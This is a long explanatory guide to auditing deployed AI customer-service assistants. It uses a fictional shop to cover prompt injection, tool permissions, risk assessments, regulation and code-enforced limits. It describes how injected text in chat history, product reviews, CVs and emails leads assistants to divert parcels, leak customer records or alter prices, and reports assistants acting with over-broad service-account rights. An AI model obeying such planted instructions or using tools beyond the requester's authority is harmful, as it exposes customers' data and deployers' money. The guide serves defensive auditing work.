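# Security audits of deployed AI assistants: what to check, and why risk assessments and conversation logs are often missing

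## What a deployed assistant consists of and what an audit of it covers

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) and that an organisation offers to its customers or staff. That organisation, the deployer, usually rents the model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and often buys the chat software from another company, the chatbot vendor. Some assistants only answer questions, while others also have tools, which are functions the model can call to read data or to act, such as looking up an order or sending an email. A security audit examines whether an outsider could make the assistant reveal or do something the deployer didn't intend, and whether anyone would notice.

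A fictional online shop has an assistant with five tools. It can search the shop's help pages, look up orders, change delivery addresses, refund up to 50 euros and email a customer a transcript of the chat. Such an assistant is quite ordinary. *AI Agent Actions*, a help page from Gorgias, which sells this kind of software to shops, lists templates for cancelling an order, replacing it or updating its shipping address, and a shop owner can switch one on from a menu.

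### One message from browser to reply

Suppose a customer writes that an order has not arrived and asks the shop to send it to an office address instead. The message starts in a widget, a small program on the shop's web page that runs in the customer's browser. The customer therefore controls the widget, so the servers need to check everything it sends.

Where the message goes next depends on which kind of chatbot plugin the shop bought. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these plugins, which add a chatbot to a website with little programming. With the seven made for WordPress, the website-building software, the site's own server calls the model provider directly, using an access key that the site owner pays for. With the other ten, the message goes first to the plugin vendor's server. The vendor holds the access keys and gives the site owner a dashboard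 for settings and logs. The shop in the example uses this second kind.

Some part of the system also has to store the conversation history, because most of these plugins send each message as a separate web request that keeps no record of the previous one. Kaya and colleagues found plugins that store the history on the site's or vendor's server, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. Eight plugins relied on the browser, and none checked that the returned history was genuine. A visitor could change the record of the assistant's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight, insert standing instructions as if the site owner had written them.

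The vendor's software then assembles the prompt, which is all the text sent to the model. It contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, and any retrieved passages. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any conversation begins. The shop's would cover tone, refund policy and topics to refuse. Retrieval means fetching passages from documents or web pages and adding them to the prompt. Usually the software matches the customer's question against stored fragments of the site and adds the closest ones. Although the shop wrote its own help pages, a stranger can write part of the prompt, because the collecting programs that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly took all the visible text on a page, including customer reviews.

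The model runs on the provider's machines and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments (here the order number and the new address). Ordinary software receives the call and runs it, so the model never touches the order system directly. The software typically logs in through a service account, which is meant for programs rather than people and often has wider access than any single customer. It then adds the result to the prompt as more text. The example takes at least two tool calls, one to find the order and one to change the address.

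The natural place to check that the order belongs to the person in the chat is between the call and the change. Gorgias offers a different check. By default, its software asks the shopper to approve irreversible actions such as a cancellation, but the shop can turn this off. This approval step protects an honest customer from a misunderstanding, but it doesn't help when the person in the chat is the attacker.

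Finally the reply goes back to the browser, possibly through filters. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, divides the handling of a message into six phases: processing the input, matching it to pre-approved answers, generating content, automated review, human review and presentation to the user. A deployer can put safeguards into any of these phases, though the model is used mainly in generating content. An assistant that answers within seconds has no real human review, so it relies more on safeguards in the other phases.

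Different parties control different parts of the assistant. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model service into five layers. The provider runs the lower three: the model and its training, the servers it runs on, and the interface that admits callers and bills them. The application developer runs the fourth, where the prompt is assembled. The fifth is the output, which includes both answers and tool actions. In the shop's case, the vendor and the shop share control of the fourth layer, since the vendor wrote the assembly code and the shop supplied the system prompt, the pages and the tool settings. The shop also runs the order system that the tools act on. It cannot see into the provider's layers, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who goes through a reseller cannot verify which model is answering without additional mechanisms.

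### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. In direct injection, the outsider is the user, who types the text into the chat. For example, a customer might talk the assistant into a refund that the shop's policy forbids. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something the assistant retrieves or a tool returns. An attacker might leave it in a product review, where it can take effect whenever another user asks about the product, until someone finds it and removes it from the store of passages. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

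People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak gets round the provider's rules on what the model may say to anyone, while prompt injection makes the assistant act against the deployer's intentions, and the request can look harmless in itself. For example, a model provider's rules don't forbid sending an email, but the shop did not want this email sent to this person.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a common attack on websites in the 2000s. A visitor typed database commands into a form field, and the database ran them because the site had pasted the visitor's text into its own command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the fix, in which the programmer sets the structure of the query first and then adds the visitor's text as a value, which the database cannot parse as a command. This works because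 SQL's grammar separates commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. As David C puts it, inside the model there is only ever the "next token" (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the stranger's review as one sequence.

Providers label each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and train the model to give system messages the most authority and tool output the least. This helps, but the label is a weak signal. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical text under different labels, so the probes could learn only the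 label's effect on the internal state. Then they applied them to a short conversation about gardening in one open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as coming from the user.

That is one conversation in one model, although Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in others. In their larger test, which is more informative for an auditor, an attacker made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when they measured the most.

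*From Models to Services* describes the same gap in architectural terms: current models have no point at which the boundary between instructions and third-party content is enforced. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The theorem does not specify how often attacks succeed, and the rate can be low. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

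Even a 0.5% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent: a person learns from failures, and a deployer may block a persistent visitor. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why David C advises deployers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to misuse its own, and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

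The right wording may get past the shop's 50-euro refund limit if the limit exists only in the system prompt, but not if the refund function itself rejects larger sums. The function may still pay 50 euros to the wrong person, which is a question of permissions. Some misuse doesn't require prompt injection. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) observes that a feature for emailing transcripts is open to abuse if nobody verifies who is asking.

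### How an audit differs from other reviews

A deployer who has none of this on file will often have the provider's published test results, a penetration test of the website, or a vendor's certificate instead. These are useful, but none of them is an audit of the assistant.

A model evaluation measures the model in a setting chosen by the evaluator, and that setting strongly affects the result. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes that figure from the May 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, the same model was hijacked in 0.5% of attempts. VentureBeat also reported a wider spread for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. In a system that worked through a graphical interface, a single attack without safeguards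 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that come through tools and outside content. Such figures help a shop choose a model, but the shop can't use them to predict what its own assistant will do, because the evaluator had neither its system prompt nor its order system.

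In a conventional penetration test, a hired tester attacks the website and its servers, looking for faults such as a missing login check. This remains necessary because an assistant is also a web application. But the usual methods assume that software behaves the same way every time, and NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that they fail on AI for that reason. A model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, the security community OWASP therefore asks testers to repeat each attack and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail. It also asks them to send crafted tool calls directly to the access controls, bypassing the model, to check whether the controls work on their own. Eurostar's chatbot shows why an assistant needs both conventional and AI-specific testing. The firm Pen Test Partners published its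 flaws in December 2025, and Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* describes them. The chatbot had ordinary web faults (HTML injection and unverified chat IDs) as well as prompt injection and a way around its guardrails.

A compliance certificate records an outside assessor's finding that an organisation's controls meet a standard, within a stated scope. A vendor's certificate covers the vendor's controls, not the shop's system prompt, choice of tools or refund settings, so a vendor can hold a clean certificate while a customer configures the product badly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that an organisation does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and to assess whether independent reviews cover the customer's own configuration at least once a year.

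An audit of the deployment examines the assistant as it runs, with the production model, prompt, tools and permissions. It does not examine how the provider trained the model or runs its servers, and its findings become less reliable whenever the provider changes the model or the shop adds a tool. Limited access can also narrow the audit. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a method for auditing agents before release and assumes that the auditor has the source code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guardrails. A shop that bought its chatbot can provide its prompt and settings, but the code belongs to the vendor. The auditor then has to ask the vendor for evidence or test the chatbot from outside, and list whatever nobody examined. The OWASP AI Exchange counts such gaps as findings in their own right.

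| Part of the audit | Question it answers | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely and how bad is it, what limits it, and who accepted the rest? | A dated document about this assistant and its tools; a named person's acceptance of the remaining risk; revisions after changes |
| Tools and permissions | What can the assistant read or do, and with whose authority? | A list of every tool with the login and data behind it; the code or setting that enforces each limit, such as the 50-euro cap |
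| Adversarial tests | How often could a tester, with permission, make it break its rules or misuse a tool? | A report giving the configuration, number of attempts, success rates and untested areas; results of retests after fixes |
| Conversation logs | Could the deployer reconstruct an exchange after a complaint or an attack? | The full record of a conversation that the reviewer picks: messages, retrieved passages, tool calls and their results |

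## The risk assessment: what it should contain and who must have one

A reviewer usually asks for the risk assessment first, since it shows what the deployer believed the assistant could do and which dangers they had considered. The assessment is only useful if it is specific. The entry "prompt injection: medium" could apply to any assistant, and a reviewer can't check it because it doesn't name a tool, a victim or a safeguard.

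A usable assessment starts with a description of the assistant that is specific enough for anyone to tell when it no longer matches the deployed system. The fictional shop would record the purpose (answering questions about orders and changing them before dispatch), the users (anyone who opens the website, logged in or not), the data (names, addresses, order histories and whatever customers type), the model version and the five tools. When any of these changes, the assessment is out of date.

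The assessment then lists the worst credible outcomes. The list should go beyond rude replies but leave out anything the chatbot couldn't do, such as emptying a bank account it has no access to. The chatbot's tools help identify these outcomes, because an attacker could misuse each one. For each outcome, the shop records the likelihood and the potential damage, with a reason for each rating, followed by the controls and the evidence that they work. Each entry also needs an owner with the power to switch the tool off. Someone with authority over the possible loss then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and signs and dates the decision.

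The last part lists the changes that require revisiting the assessment. A new tool or model clearly belongs on the list, and so does a new group of users, which is easier to overlook. If the shop lets its suppliers use the same assistant, different people can try to misuse it and different records are accessible, even though the software hasn't changed.

### One entry written out

Suppose the shop's order numbers run in sequence and appear on packing slips, and the address tool logs in through a service account that can edit any order. The shop sends 3,000 parcels a month, worth 70 euros each on average. These details are invented.

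| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What could happen | A stranger gives the assistant another customer's order number and has the parcel sent to a different address. |
| Why it would work | The address tool accepts any valid order number. Nothing checks that the order belongs to the person in the chat. |
| Worst credible outcome | The stranger works through neighbouring order numbers and diverts 20 parcels before customers complain. Replacements cost about 1,400 euros, and the shop has to explain itself to 20 customers. |
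| Likelihood today | High. The attack needs one packing slip and no technical skill. |
| Impact | Moderate for the shop, possibly serious for a customer who was waiting for something urgent. |
| Controls that don't count | The system prompt tells the model to ask for an email address, but the model can be talked out of it. The "confirm change" button doesn't help, because the stranger presses it. |
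| Controls required | The order system rejects a change unless the order belongs to the logged-in account. Customers without an account confirm through a link sent to the email address on the order. The shop emails the customer about every change and holds the parcel for 12 hours. |
| Evidence | A tester calls the address tool directly, without the model, using somebody else's order number. The call must fail. Record the date and the result. |
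| What remains | Someone who controls the customer's email or shop account can still divert a parcel. Hidden text in a product review could also make the assistant change the order of the customer who is reading about that product. Likelihood low, impact unchanged. |
| Owner and decision | The head of customer service owns the entry. The managing director accepts the remaining risk for 12 months. The tool stays off until the test passes. |
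| Reopen when | The shop adds a tool that touches orders, changes its login system, vendor or model, or opens the assistant to a new audience; or a customer reports a diverted parcel. |

Most of this entry is ordinary access control in the order system, so a new model would not weaken it. The ownership check doesn't help against the hidden review text, though, because the real owner of the order is in the chat and the check passes. The confirmation button does help there, provided that the shop's own software, and not the model, displays the new address. The entry also leaves out the lookup tool, which might reveal a customer's home address to a stranger and needs its own entry.

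### The dispute over Snap's My AI

A regulator's investigation of Snapchat's chatbot shows what can go wrong when a risk assessment gives ratings without reasons. Snap launched My AI, which runs on OpenAI's models, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. Under UK data protection law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The DPIA must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. If the risk stays high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), before it begins the processing.

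Snap had a DPIA, dated three days before launch, and had revised it three times by the end of May. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the risk assessment in these versions as cursory, a table of single words with no explanation. For users aged 13 to 17, all four versions rated the likelihood of harm "probable", the severity "significant" and the overall risk "high". They also rated the risk remaining after safeguards "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap had not consulted the ICO. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken both duties, and proposed to make it stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA.

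Snap replied that "high" was a mistake for "medium". According to a senior executive's witness statement, meetings in the week before the launch had settled on "medium", but somebody recorded it wrongly and nobody on the team noticed in the later versions. The ICO accepted this explanation but remarked that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process that Snap called rigorous. The assessment gave no reasoning beside the rating, so readers had nothing to check it against.

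The listed controls had also stopped matching the product. Three of the early versions listed, as a safeguard, a notice warning first-time users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this warning to a support page and didn't record why. A reviewer can catch such mismatches by opening the assistant and looking for each listed control.

Snap sent the ICO a fifth version of its risk assessment in November 2023. It described each step in the flow of data between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and gave retention periods. For each of seven risks, it gave the origin, likelihood, severity, safeguards and the level of risk that remained with those safeguards in place. It also listed other safeguards Snap had considered and rejected. In May 2024 the ICO found that this version complied and took no enforcement action. The ICO made no final finding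 that the earlier versions had broken the law.

The law firm Slaughter and May saw the outcome as a sign that the regulator was pro-innovation and had worked with the company. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, another law firm, warned against dismissing it as "nothing to see here". Both readings are fair, but a security reviewer should note that the ICO had to decide very little. It applied a High Court test of whether an organisation used "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry", so it checked that Snap had considered the questions, not whether its answers were right. For example, it made no finding on Snap's view that people would be more guarded with My AI than with older search services.

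Even in the accepted version, the rating words mean little without the text around them. "Probable" and "significant" combine to give an overall rating of "high" for unsuitable content shown to teenagers, but "medium" for the handling of sensitive data. The seven risks, as the ICO lists them, don't include prompt injection, so a DPIA can satisfy a regulator without covering most of what a security assessment should.

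### Which laws and standards ask for one

Most of the documents a reviewer might cite are voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in 2024. Organisations that follow the framework write down a system's purpose and setting, measure and treat its risks, and document the risks that remain. The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and includes prompt injection under information security. NIST doesn't prescribe a format, so two organisations can follow the framework and produce very different documents.

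ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and outside assessors can certify that an organisation meets it. It requires a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and management's approval of the risk that remains. It also requires a separate assessment of effects on people and society, for which ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) offers guidance. A certified organisation's risk assessment still needs entries for the particular assistant being audited.

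The UK government's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is closer to a security reviewer's concerns. ETSI, a European standards body, based its technical standard TS 104 223 on the code. Under the code, operators are to model threats to their AI systems, and to do so again when they add or change a setting. The shop would therefore reopen its assessment if it switched on a refund tool from a vendor's menu.

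Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors check that the organisation classifies its AI applications by purpose, data sensitivity, business impact and security risk. They also check that a documented risk assessment supports the approval of any tool that can take actions, and that the organisation formally accepts the risk whenever it postpones a fix.

California requires a risk assessment form, but only from state bodies. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), or SIMM 5305-F, applies to purchases, renewals and systems built in-house. It also applies to free tools if staff enter state data, and to tools an agency acquired before the form existed. Existing tools are easy to miss because there is no purchase to prompt a review. The agency's chief information officer enters the model version, the business process,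 the safeguards and any features the agency will disable. An information security officer rates the damage from a leak, data corruption or an outage.

The highest rating decides the overall level. The form lists chatbots as an example of moderate risk, and personal or confidential data raises the level to high. Both levels require a second part, which contains mandatory safeguards and questions about correcting errors, exporting logs and checking that the risk level hasn't changed. The chief information officer and the information security officer both sign.

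The form still has gaps. Officials rate how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is, and there is no line for accepting the remaining risk. For public chatbots, the suggested safeguards include a test plan with "crafty prompts", but the danger listed beside it is that such prompts will train the model, and prompt injection works without any training. The chatbot suggestions also don't cover a tool that acts for the wrong person, so an official could work through them carefully and never think of the diverted parcel. Human verification of the output, one of the mandatory safeguards, is hard to carry out when a chatbot answers the public within seconds.

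### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places fewer duties on an ordinary shop chatbot than many deployers may expect. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels is not a high-risk system, so the Act's heavier duties, such as risk management, technical documentation, log-keeping and human oversight, do not apply to it. High-risk systems are those used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety components of regulated products. Some deployers of these systems, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

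The high-risk duties don't yet apply to anyone. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for products. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

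Two duties do affect the shop in December 2026. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the July regulation it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. And since 2 August, the "provider" of an AI system must ensure that people are told they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. The Act uses the word "provider" differently from the AI industry. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, classify a company as a provider if it builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name, even if it rents the model. If the shop uses a vendor's ready-made product, the vendor is normally the provider. With some exceptions, providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and the grace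 period for older systems ended on 2 December.

A shop can therefore comply with the AI Act without writing down who can change a delivery address. Data protection law is more likely to require a document, because the EU's GDPR contains the same DPIA duty as the UK's version. An assistant that handles names, addresses and free text may meet the DPIA's high-risk test, depending on the case. A shop that decides its assistant doesn't meet the test should record why.

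| Instrument | Must the shop follow it? | What reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | No | No single event; NIST treats the work as continuous |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | No, unless it wants certification or a contract demands it | Planned intervals and significant changes |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | A new or changed setting |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | No | Provider changes, model updates, retraining |
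| DPIA | Yes, if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | A change in the risk |
| California's form | No, state bodies only | A renewal, or features that the form did not describe |
| EU AI Act | No assessment required for an ordinary assistant | Nothing, unless a new use makes the system high-risk |

### How short an assessment can be

A bot that only answers questions from help pages cannot divert a parcel, so its owner may reasonably ask why it needs anything like California's form, which runs to 28 pages with its guidance. EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument when they softened the duty on staff knowledge, citing the burden on smaller companies. Longer documents also leave more room for copied errors, such as the wrong rating that Snap's team carried through four versions of its DPIA.

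The argument against a short form is that the person who calls the bot simple is often the one who wants to launch it. People also tend to describe a system in a way that gets it the label they want. Law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many suppliers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment and public-sector decisions. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a supplier may not be able to avoid the high-risk label by excluding those uses in its terms of service. A deployer can similarly understate a bot's risk by writing "help-page bot" on a form and adding tools afterwards.

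Two common reasons for giving a bot a low risk rating deserve particular suspicion. The first is that the bot handles no personal data. Snap acknowledged in its fifth DPIA that people may type sensitive details into any free-text chat, and a shop's customers will do so even if nobody asks them to. The second is that the bot reads only the shop's own pages, but those pages may include reviews written by strangers.

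Lawmakers have tried to limit this in different ways. The California Department of Technology reserves the right to audit systems that agencies rate as low-risk. Under the AI Act, a provider that judges a system in a listed area to pose no significant risk must document its reasons before release, and authorities can ask to see them. A plain customer-service bot falls outside the listed areas, so this rule doesn't require a document for it either.

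One page is enough for a help-page bot if it states the facts that make the bot harmless, in a form that somebody else can check. The shop could write:

> This assistant answers questions from 43 help pages that only our staff can edit. It does not read reviews or other websites. It has no tools and no login to any other system. Customers can type anything, including private details, and the vendor stores it. The worst credible outcomes are a wrong answer about returns that we have to honour, and a leak of stored chats. The head of customer service accepts these risks until next June. This assessment is no longer valid if we add a tool, a source that outsiders can edit, or a customer login.

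A reviewer with access to the vendor's dashboard can check most of these statements in an hour by comparing them with the sources and tools currently switched on. If any statement is false, the shop has to write the full assessment instead of the short form.

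## The tool inventory and the permissions behind each tool

Once an assistant has tools, a one-page assessment is not enough. A reviewer also needs a tool inventory that lists every function the model can call, along with the login, data and permissions behind each one. The assistant itself is an unreliable source for this list, though asking it is the quickest way to get one. The model receives only each tool's name, description and argument format. The login is stored in the software that runs the call, so the prompt doesn't show whether the account behind "look up order" can also delete orders. The model may also name tools that don't exist.

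The vendor's descriptions are a little better, but they give a tool's purpose, not the full range of what it can do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how much a reader can infer from such descriptions. A language model read the descriptions of 100 tools and listed the kinds of action each could take. For 69% of the tools, its list fully matched the one that human annotators agreed on. Yan included ambiguous tools on purpose, so the match rate might be higher for an ordinary set. However, the annotators read the same descriptions, and nobody ran the tools to see what they did.

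### Building the list from settings and credentials

A more reliable method is to check both the assistant and the systems it connects to. The vendor's dashboard (or the code, if the shop wrote its own assistant) shows which tools are active. The order system, the payment provider and the mail service each have a page of keys, logins and connected apps. The reviewer picks out those that belong to the assistant or its vendor and matches them to the tools. Any tool without a known login needs an explanation. If a login matches no tool, it may be left over from a trial, and anyone who steals it from the vendor can use it without going through the assistant.

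Switching off a connection in the dashboard doesn't prove that access has ended. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports on a month-long red-team exercise against two assistants that employees were using in Slack, a workplace chat program. In that exercise, access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after an explicit disconnection. The reviewer therefore has to check in GitHub, or in the shop's case the order system, whether the old key still works.

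For each login, the reviewer then reads the permissions in the system that issued it. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, shows why. During a routine look at a large company's public AI assistant, the German firm Security Research Labs found that somebody had left a debugging feature on, which exposed the administrator's password. The administration pages displayed live access tokens, which are temporary keys that the company's identity system had issued to the assistant's users. The token the researchers decoded gave access to the profile of everyone in the company's directory, which held millions of accounts. They confirmed this with one sample request, and the company has since fixed the faults.

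Nobody had to trick the model, so a test made only of hostile chat messages would have missed the problem. An inventory could have caught it by showing that the tokens gave access to far more than the profile of the person logging in, or that the platform stored them in readable form. Rehme and colleagues blame the pressure to launch quickly, which keeps attention on the model rather than the systems around it.

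Permissions also grow after launch. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an assistant read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it a broad role instead of rethinking the design. Least privilege means giving each tool only the access its task needs. To maintain it, Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose, and a new approval when the workflow changes materially. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds that organisations should regularly compare their register of agents with those running, and refuse any key not in the register.

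### The shop's five tools

The fictional shop's inventory might look like this. The last column records what the reviewer found, which is not what the shop should have.

| Tool | Identity it runs under | Data it can read | Effects | Can the shop undo them? | Who can influence the inputs | Limits and approvals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | The vendor's search index; no login to the shop's systems | Help pages, product pages, customer reviews | Adds text to the prompt | Nothing to undo | Staff; anyone who writes a review | None |
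| Look up an order | Service account that can read and edit every order | All customers' names, addresses and order histories | Shows personal data in the chat | No | The person in the chat; authors of reviews that the search tool returned | The order number must exist |
| Change a delivery address | The same service account | The same | Sends a parcel somewhere else | Only before dispatch | The same | The order must not have left; the customer presses "confirm change" |
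| Refund | A payment key that can refund any payment | Payment amounts and dates | Money leaves the shop | Rarely | The same | 50 euros per conversation, enforced by the refund function |
| Email a transcript | The shop's mail account, which can write to anyone | The current chat, including any order details in it | Sends a message in the shop's name | No | The same, and the person in the chat types the recipient's address | None |

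Some problems appear only when a reviewer compares the inventory's rows. The lookup tool needs to read orders but shares a login that can edit them. A stranger can combine order lookup with transcript emailing to send another customer's home address to any mailbox, even though each tool seems harmless alone. Because the search tool reads reviews, anyone who writes a review can influence the other four tools.

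### The confused deputy

The address tool has a weakness that security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide powers uses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it formally. Let R be the set of pairs (x, resource) where x is a person or program permitted to use the resource. The problem occurs when an agent uses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, and the assistant answers because it has access.

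Beede found this failure in the Slack exercise, where assistants acted through service accounts with excessive privileges instead of the permissions of the employee who was asking. In threads with several people, one assistant leaked email and Zoom data belonging to other employees, so it also matters whether the software tracks whose request it is carrying out. Other attacks extracted part of a service account's credentials and got a phishing message posted to a channel that all staff could read. The poster doesn't report how often each attack worked, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how likely these failures are elsewhere.

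The definition doesn't cover an attack through a product review, because the customer in the chat owns the order and (user, resource) is in R. David C repeats a rule that covers both cases, taken from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A review's author has no power over anyone's order, so an assistant that has just read the review should have none either.

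Common software for building assistants leaves it to the developer to check whether each tool call is permitted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks a call's details, such as the account number or amount, before running it. A shop that lists "refund" among the permitted tools, for example, still needs a rule for who may receive a refund. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's normal path carried out a call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. Developers can add the missing check, and Stripe's own servers may apply further rules that the public code doesn't show.

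### Limits that code enforces

The most direct remedy is to run each tool with the customer's own rights. The order system then applies the same rule as on the website and returns an error for somebody else's order number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's rights as the maximum and advises deployers to go lower where they can. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) explains why the maximum is still too much. If the software passes the user's login token straight to the agent, anyone who takes over the agent can do everything that user can. In Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app*, the safe permissions are those that the agent, the user and the resource all allow. For instance, a customer may be able to close an account on the website, but the assistant doesn't need permission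 to do so.

Guests have no account whose permissions a tool could use, so software outside the model has to verify their identity, for example through the emailed link in the shop's risk assessment. Having the model do this check can expose confidential data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund assistant that verified a customer by comparing the details in the chat with the customer's record. That record also contained an internal risk level, a watchlist flag and staff notes about past refunds, which the assistant was not supposed to reveal. If a verification function had returned only "identity confirmed, not eligible", the assistant would not have had this information to leak.

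Each tool should also accept as few arguments as possible and check them. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes a travel-booking assistant whose tool for updating a booking could also edit the price. A tester changed the price from $1,000 to zero with a chat message. The shop's address tool should accept an order and an address and reject everything else. The transcript tool shouldn't accept a recipient, since the software can take the email address from the verified account.

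The security company Zenity showed that an AI agent can leak customer records when the sender of a message also chooses who receives the answer. Its researchers built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The replica's customer records were in a test copy of Salesforce, a sales database (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Any email to the agent's inbox triggered it, according to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*. The researchers' emails first got it to name its tools and data sources, and then to send them dozens of complete customer records, all without an employee seeing or approving anything.

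Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that April. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix mainly filters out malicious messages, and warned that a differently worded message could still get through. Zenity sells protection for such agents, but its warning fits what is known about prompt injection. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports that Zenity's Michael Bargury called AI guardrails "soft" at the Black Hat conference and recommended hard boundaries. Here, a lookup that returned only the verified sender's record would have contained the damage whatever the email said.

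Mellafe Zuvic built such a boundary as a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It blocks any tool that isn't on its list, any account or recipient outside an approved set, and any amount outside a set range. It also rejects payments without a trusted reference number, which helps prevent duplicate refunds, and blocks the call if the program itself hits an error. Even a check this simple needs testing. An early version accepted an amount that was not a number, because such a value is never greater than the limit. After this was corrected, the program blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could learn from each refusal.

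### Adding up the refunds

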